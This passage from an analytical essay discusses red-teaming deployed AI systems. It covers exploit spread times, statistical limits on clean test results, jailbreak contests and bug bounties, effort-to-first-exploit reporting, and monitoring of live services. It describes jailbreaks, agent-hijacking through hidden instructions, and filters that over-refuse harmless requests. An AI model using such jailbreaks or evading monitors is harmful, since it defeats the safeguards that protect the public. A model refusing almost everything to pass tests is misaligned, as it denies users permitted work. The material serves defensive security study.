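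Shorter delays have a security benefit, because adversaries can study a public model from the day of its release. If they need eight weeks on average to find an exploit, there is a 41% chance that they will have one after 30 days, and they are nearly certain to have one after 18 months. These figures are probably too high, because some of those exploits would fail against a military version with different instructions and safeguards.

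But the 30-day target is for replacing models, not repairing them. A more capable model is not necessarily harder to exploit, and a new one may have weaknesses that the old one lacked. The target also sets no time limit for fixing an exploit in a model that soldiers already use.

The memo accepts more risk in return for speed, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Waivers could remove pointless delays, but the F-35's history is a reason to be careful about which tests to drop.

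The department plans to track how quickly its projects deploy AI, how much people use it and what effect it has on missions. None of these directly measures how long an exploit keeps working. A project could therefore meet every speed target while an enemy used the same exploit against one model after another.

### Schedules, alarms and varied versions

Updates triggered by detection are best when failures are easy to see and repairs are quick. A chatbot company that monitors conversations can sometimes meet both conditions. But under this policy, an exploit nobody notices can last indefinitely. Suppose an owner notices nine exploits in ten and repairs those within a week. With E at eight weeks, the first unnoticed exploit arrives after about 89 weeks on average, and the system then stays exposed until some unrelated change happens to block the exploit.

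Scheduled updates are better when failures look like bad luck, as they might when a drone misses its target in fog. They also suit equipment that has to come in for maintenance anyway and operators who need time to train. But the owner needs a way to find exploits, or each update will fix them only by accident.

The Air Force updates its systems in regular blocks and has a faster route for urgent and emergency changes. Most owners should probably do the same. Regular updates limit how long an unnoticed exploit can last, if the update cancels it, and the faster route deals with exploits too dangerous to leave until the next scheduled update.

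An operator can also field several different versions at once. Suppose a customs service has four versions of its scanner model, with no weaknesses in common, and smugglers divide their attempts equally among them. Each version then receives a quarter of the attempts and takes 32 weeks to exploit instead of eight. If the service updates each version every eight weeks, the exposed share falls from 37% to 12%, the same as for a single version updated every two weeks.

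That calculation is optimistic because it would no longer hold if one exploit worked on all four versions, as the ring attack did on several Go programs. Smugglers who could tell the scanners apart would also send their parcels to whichever one they could beat. Varied versions work best when adversaries cannot tell which one they face and when all the units failing at once would be a disaster.

Fielding several versions of a system at once doesn't reduce testing, because four versions each updated every eight weeks need as many rounds of tests as one version updated every two. It can also create extra work. DOT&E warned in 2020 that the F-35's reprogramming laboratory lacked adequate plans for supporting all the configurations already in service, although those differed because of successive upgrades rather than an effort to confuse an enemy.

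## Red-teaming before and after a system is fielded

The best interval between updates depends on how long adversaries need to find an exploit. To learn this before adversaries start looking, owners usually employ a red team, people or programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses first. If the red team finds an exploit, the owner knows what to fix, but it is much less clear what the owner has learned if the team finds nothing.

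### What a clean result allows

Surgeons have a similar problem estimating the risk of a complication that has not happened yet. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) give a simple rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If none of n patients has had the complication, and n is above 30, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n.

The rule comes from asking how likely a success could be before a clean record became too surprising. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives:

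(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts against a system and all of them fail. The chance of success could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. If the system then has 10,000 hostile encounters a day, adversaries could succeed up to 30 times a day. To lower that limit to one success a day, the red team would need to make 30,000 attempts without a single success.

The 30 is an upper limit on the average number of successes per day. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, warn that people have wrongly used the rule of three to set a limit on the number of future events. Even if the average were exactly 30, about one day in twenty would have 40 or more successes.

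The rule also holds only if attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* points out. Red teams rarely meet either condition. If ten testers each try a single idea 100 times, their 1,000 attempts may provide little more evidence than ten independent attempts. For ten failed attempts, the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 26% on the chance that the next tester's idea works.

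A team that wants to establish a limit as low as the 0.3% from 1,000 clean attempts also has to check its scoring carefully. In its public contest in February 2025, Anthropic used an automated grader to decide whether an answer was detailed enough to be harmful. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that rerunning the grader with some corrections would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions, which is almost as large as that limit.

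The biggest problem is that adversaries don't choose their attempts at random. Once somebody has a working exploit, they use it every time, so the chance of success per encounter may jump from 0.3% to nearly 100%, and the 30 successes a day could become thousands. The program trained to build rings of stones beat KataGo 97% of the time, though an estimate based on KataGo's three years of public games would have put the chance of losing to a ring as tiny.

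Counting people can make more sense than counting attempts. None of the 183 participants in Anthropic's earlier private test found a universal jailbreak, despite a reward of up to $15,000. If each person counts as one attempt, the upper limit on the share of people who could find one is 3/183, or 1.6%. In the public contest, one of the 339 participants found one, or 0.3%. This is consistent with the private result, even before allowing for the private test's stricter filters. A system that 1% of attackers can beat will often survive a test by 183 people and still be broken soon after its public release.

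### Choosing the attackers

Novices are useful for red-teaming a system that few people have attacked before. For example, visitors found exploits in OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot. Most novices achieve little against a stronger system, however, and only 29 of the 3,193 teams in the OpenAI Five Arena won a game.

A crowd is still useful against a strong system because it brings in talented people the owner would not have thought to hire. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the best performer on Gray Swan's original contest platform, which opened in September 2024 when most targets were chatbots, was a lawyer from Melbourne. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking AI agents takes much more technical skill and fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. He also thought that an undergraduate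 from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience.

Experts do better than novices once the obvious tricks stop working, and in FAR.AI's tests expertise made a tenfold difference for some chatbots. An owner with a limited budget should probably start with novices and save the experts for whatever the novices can't break, because experts are too expensive to use on exploits that any visitor would find.

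Testers also need freedom to behave strangely. The Marines who got past DARPA's camera moved in ways that the engineers had never shown it, so a test plan written by the same engineers would probably have left those movements out. Owners should pay testers for finding any failure that a real adversary could cause, however silly the method looks. Some rules are necessary to protect outsiders. Gray Swan requires a person to supervise each agent under test and bans anyone who lets an agent run out of control, but neither rule limits what a contestant can try against the target.

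The owner should also have a program search a private copy of the system for weaknesses, which is how researchers found the rings that KataGo's users had missed. Owners have an advantage over most adversaries because they can start the attacking program on weak early versions of their system.

An automated search for weaknesses may fail only because it was stopped too early, as the KataGo search would have if the researchers had ended it halfway. Similarly, the UK's AI Security Institute found that AI agents' measured capabilities change when evaluators let them use more computing power. A team that uses agents as attackers should therefore report how much computing power it allowed them, and ideally test several amounts.

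After a machine has found an exploit, people should try to copy it by hand, because they may be able to adapt it to systems that usually beat the machine, as Kellin Pelrine did against Leela Zero. The red team can also roughly estimate the spread time by describing the exploit to people with different levels of skill and recording how long each takes to use it successfully. An exploit that a good engineer needs a month to learn is less urgent than one that anybody can copy from a video, such as putting traffic cones on driverless taxis.

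Red-teamers should attack a system again after every repair, because it may stop the old exploit and still lose to a variation, as KataGo did. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, cites Anthropic's figure that Fable 5's new filter blocked the technique Amazon had reported in over 99% of cases, but that figure covers only a known technique. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong", which is more reassuring if its staff looked for new techniques.

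The Fable 5 filter also flagged harmless coding requests more often than before. A red team should measure these false alarms along with security, because otherwise the easiest way to pass its tests is to refuse almost everything.

### Reporting effort to first exploit

When a red team reports that a system passed, it often means that the team ran out of time or money. Effort to first exploit is a more informative measure. It is the number of hours, attempts or units of computing power the team used before it had a working exploit. If the team never found one, it should report the total it used. Anthropic did this for the 2026 version of its filters. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

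The number of hours a red team needs to find an exploit is more useful than a passing result, because the system's owner can use it to estimate roughly when adversaries will find one. Suppose a red team needed 300 hours, and the owner thinks adversaries will spend a total of 50 hours a week on the system. They should then find the first exploit in about six weeks, and the owner can use that estimate to choose an update interval. The 50 hours may be badly wrong, but the owner can redo the calculation after seeing how many people attack.

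One team's result is a very noisy measurement. If the chance of success per hour is constant and a team took seven hours, the true average time to success could be anywhere from 2 to 280 hours. (This is the same calculation as for the first win in the OpenAI Five Arena.) If five independent teams averaged seven hours, the range would shrink to between 3.4 and 22 hours. A large red team is therefore worth dividing into several that don't share notes, at least until each has found its first exploit, even though they will waste time repeating one another's failures.

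Some testers publish a success rate per attempt instead. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an adversary would need about 50 attempts for an even chance of breaking Astra's safeguards and 12 for Neon's. But Gray Swan gets its attacks from public contests, and an adversary who knew which of them worked best would need fewer attempts. Gray Swan also sells this kind of testing, so it benefits if AI developers worry about its numbers.

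The effort an exploit takes doesn't measure how much damage it can do. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks make the model less capable, cutting its score on a difficult science test from 74% to as low as 32%. An easy exploit that degrades a chatbot's answers may matter less than one that takes more work but leaves the chatbot fully capable.

The industry has started to develop scales for rating jailbreaks. Quartz (2026) describes a draft by Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easy the jailbreak is to discover. The last criterion is close to effort to first exploit. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system in November 2026 similar to CVSS,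 the usual severity scale for software flaws.

The effort needed to break a system depends on the red team as well as the system, so a company that wanted an impressive figure could hire beginners. Effort also falls as attack tools improve. If the AI Security Institute's automated method saved its experts most of the seven hours they once needed by hand, the old figure would be misleading, even if nobody had changed the model.

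Testers can partly account for improvements in attack tools by attacking an old version of the system alongside the new one. Suppose a team needed ten hours to beat version 1 last year. This year, with better tools, an equally skilled team needs five hours for version 1 and 20 for version 2. Version 2 is four times as hard to beat as version 1 with this year's tools, but the published figures would only have doubled, from ten hours to 20. This method works best when the second team hasn't seen version 1 before, because otherwise it may remember what worked.

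The red team should also publish its members' experience, their level of access and the tools they used, and the system's owner should treat the result as out of date after a few months. These steps don't make the measure precise, but a pass depends just as much on the team's skill and tools, and readers can't see that from the pass alone.

### Military and company programmes since 2025

Little is known about how well military AI would withstand a determined red team. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) reports no test results but announces SABER, a programme to produce some. Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, who runs the programme, said there was no well-developed capability for finding vulnerabilities in AI systems already on the battlefield. Researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could inspect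 the AI's inner workings.

SABER aims to build a model red team and test it in a series of realistic exercises. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the targets are autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could be in service within one to three years. The red team is supposed to keep adopting new attack methods as they appear, and Bastian wanted to learn how an adversary might combine several methods to do real harm. Combined attacks are a sensible priority, since the split-pushing team in the OpenAI Five Arena won by exploiting several weaknesses together.

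DARPA asked for SABER proposals by May 2025 and planned for the programme to last 24 months, so on that schedule it can't finish before mid-2027. Meanwhile, the American military will field many new models under its 30-day target. The teams fielding them would benefit from SABER's methods before then, even if the methods are unfinished.

AI companies rely partly on bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty for a later model into a permanent private programme and doubled the main reward. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that rewards for ordinary software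 flaws are higher.

| Programme | Date | Money | What earns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public contest | February 2025 | $20,000 top prize; $55,000 paid in all | one jailbreak for eight questions on chemical weapons |
| OpenAI's biology bounty, GPT-5 | from September 2025 | $25,000 top prize | one prompt that unlocks ten questions |
| OpenAI's biology bounty, GPT-5.6 | from July 2026 | $50,000 top prize | one universal jailbreak |
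| Gray Swan's contest for AI agents | October–November 2026 | $300,000 in all | hidden instructions that hijack an agent |
| OpenAI's software bounty | from November 2026 | $172,000 at most, with bonuses | an exceptional flaw in ordinary software |

An unclaimed reward is weaker evidence that a system is secure when the reward is small. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for the best-defended models would cost more than $14,000 by its method. At that cost, a $25,000 reward is worth pursuing only for someone who expects at least a 56% chance of winning it, while a $50,000 reward requires at least a 28% chance. Outsiders may therefore leave a small reward unclaimed because they don't expect to recover their costs, even though a criminal who expected to make millions would have gone ahead with the search.

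OpenAI selects who can take part in its biology bounty and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement keeps dangerous jailbreaks from spreading, but it also prevents participants from telling anyone how hard they tried. Outsiders therefore can't learn much from an unclaimed reward unless OpenAI publishes the number of participants and their total hours.

Contests can also serve several companies at once. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI jointly paid for the $300,000 contest, in which Gray Swan released new scenarios every week, making it harder for early discoveries to dominate the results. Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, gives a rough baseline for how much effort attacks take. Fredrikson recalls that contestants often broke Chinese open models within minutes, while models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took them many hours, though usually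 no more than about a day.

### Monitoring a system in service

Real adversaries outnumber any red team and will eventually try things it did not. A system's owner can use their attempts as further tests if somebody is watching. Anthropic deliberately did not do this in its contest, keeping its filters unchanged for the whole week so that participants could work on a fixed target. The company says that in real use it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the filters, investigate them, and update the filters if those users had found a weakness.

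Repeated alarms are much better evidence of misuse than single ones. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. In a service with a million conversations a day, that is about 10,000 false alarms a day, far too many for people to investigate. But a user who has ten harmless conversations has only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of setting off three or more alarms by accident. That assumes the errors are independent, which they won't be for a chemistry teacher who asks about reactions every day. The service's owner should therefore have someone look at the conversations before closing the account. An adversary can also spread attempts over many accounts, so it helps to group attempts by method as well as by user.

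A monitor that needs little compute can check every exchange if a more careful filter reviews what it flags. In Anthropic's 2026 filters, a simple program first examines the model's internal activity during each exchange. It sends suspicious exchanges to a more powerful filter that examines both the question and the answer. Because the first stage doesn't refuse anything by itself, it can raise many false alarms without annoying customers. Together, the two stages add about 1% to computing costs, and during a month of real traffic they refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

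Filters only catch what looks suspicious, so the system's owner should also log failures. The log should record who was involved and what they did, because the overall failure rate can hide an exploit, as it did in the OpenAI Five Arena.

Failures that a system rated as unlikely deserve special attention. KataGo often put its chance of winning above 99% until the move before it lost a ring. If those estimates were right, it would lose fewer than one in 100 games from such positions, and the chance of three such losses in a row to one opponent would be less than one in a million. An alarm for these losses could have exposed the ring attack after a few games, without anyone knowing what a ring was. The customs scanner would need random checks to raise a similar alarm, because nobody otherwise finds out what was in the parcels it let through.

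The log also has to be detailed enough for engineers to reproduce a failure. OpenAI's software bounty pays extra for high-quality reports, because a reliable demonstration isolates the flaw and shows when an attacker could exploit it. If the recording survives a crash, a drone that records its camera's video and its decisions would help engineers similarly.

Someone then needs to act on all this, which is a good reason to keep a permanent red team. Its members can test whether a strange loss is repeatable, look for variations before engineers settle on a repair, and attack the repair before it goes into service. OpenAI's engineers already use its models to find software flaws and test fixes. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would join its staff in using the models to attack OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's software bounty also sets aside money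 for short campaigns against features while they are new, when the first adversaries are likely to arrive.

A permanent team can also test the monitoring. The AI Security Institute has tested the monitors that leading AI companies use internally. If the team attacks the live system without telling the people who watch it, the owner learns how long they take to notice, which is otherwise hard to predict.

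The owner can shorten the rest of the repair time by preparing some repairs in advance. Anthropic trains its filters on examples that an AI generates from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden, so staff can add to the list and generate new examples when a new kind of attack appears. Fable 5 also falls back to an older model, Opus 4.8, when its filters block a request. A camera's fallback might be an extra guard, or a stricter setting that raises more false alarms.

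Repairs prepared in advance need testing before anyone depends on them, including a count of how many harmless requests they would block. The red team can attack a small part of the service with an exploit it has kept secret, while the owner times how long the repair takes to reach every machine.
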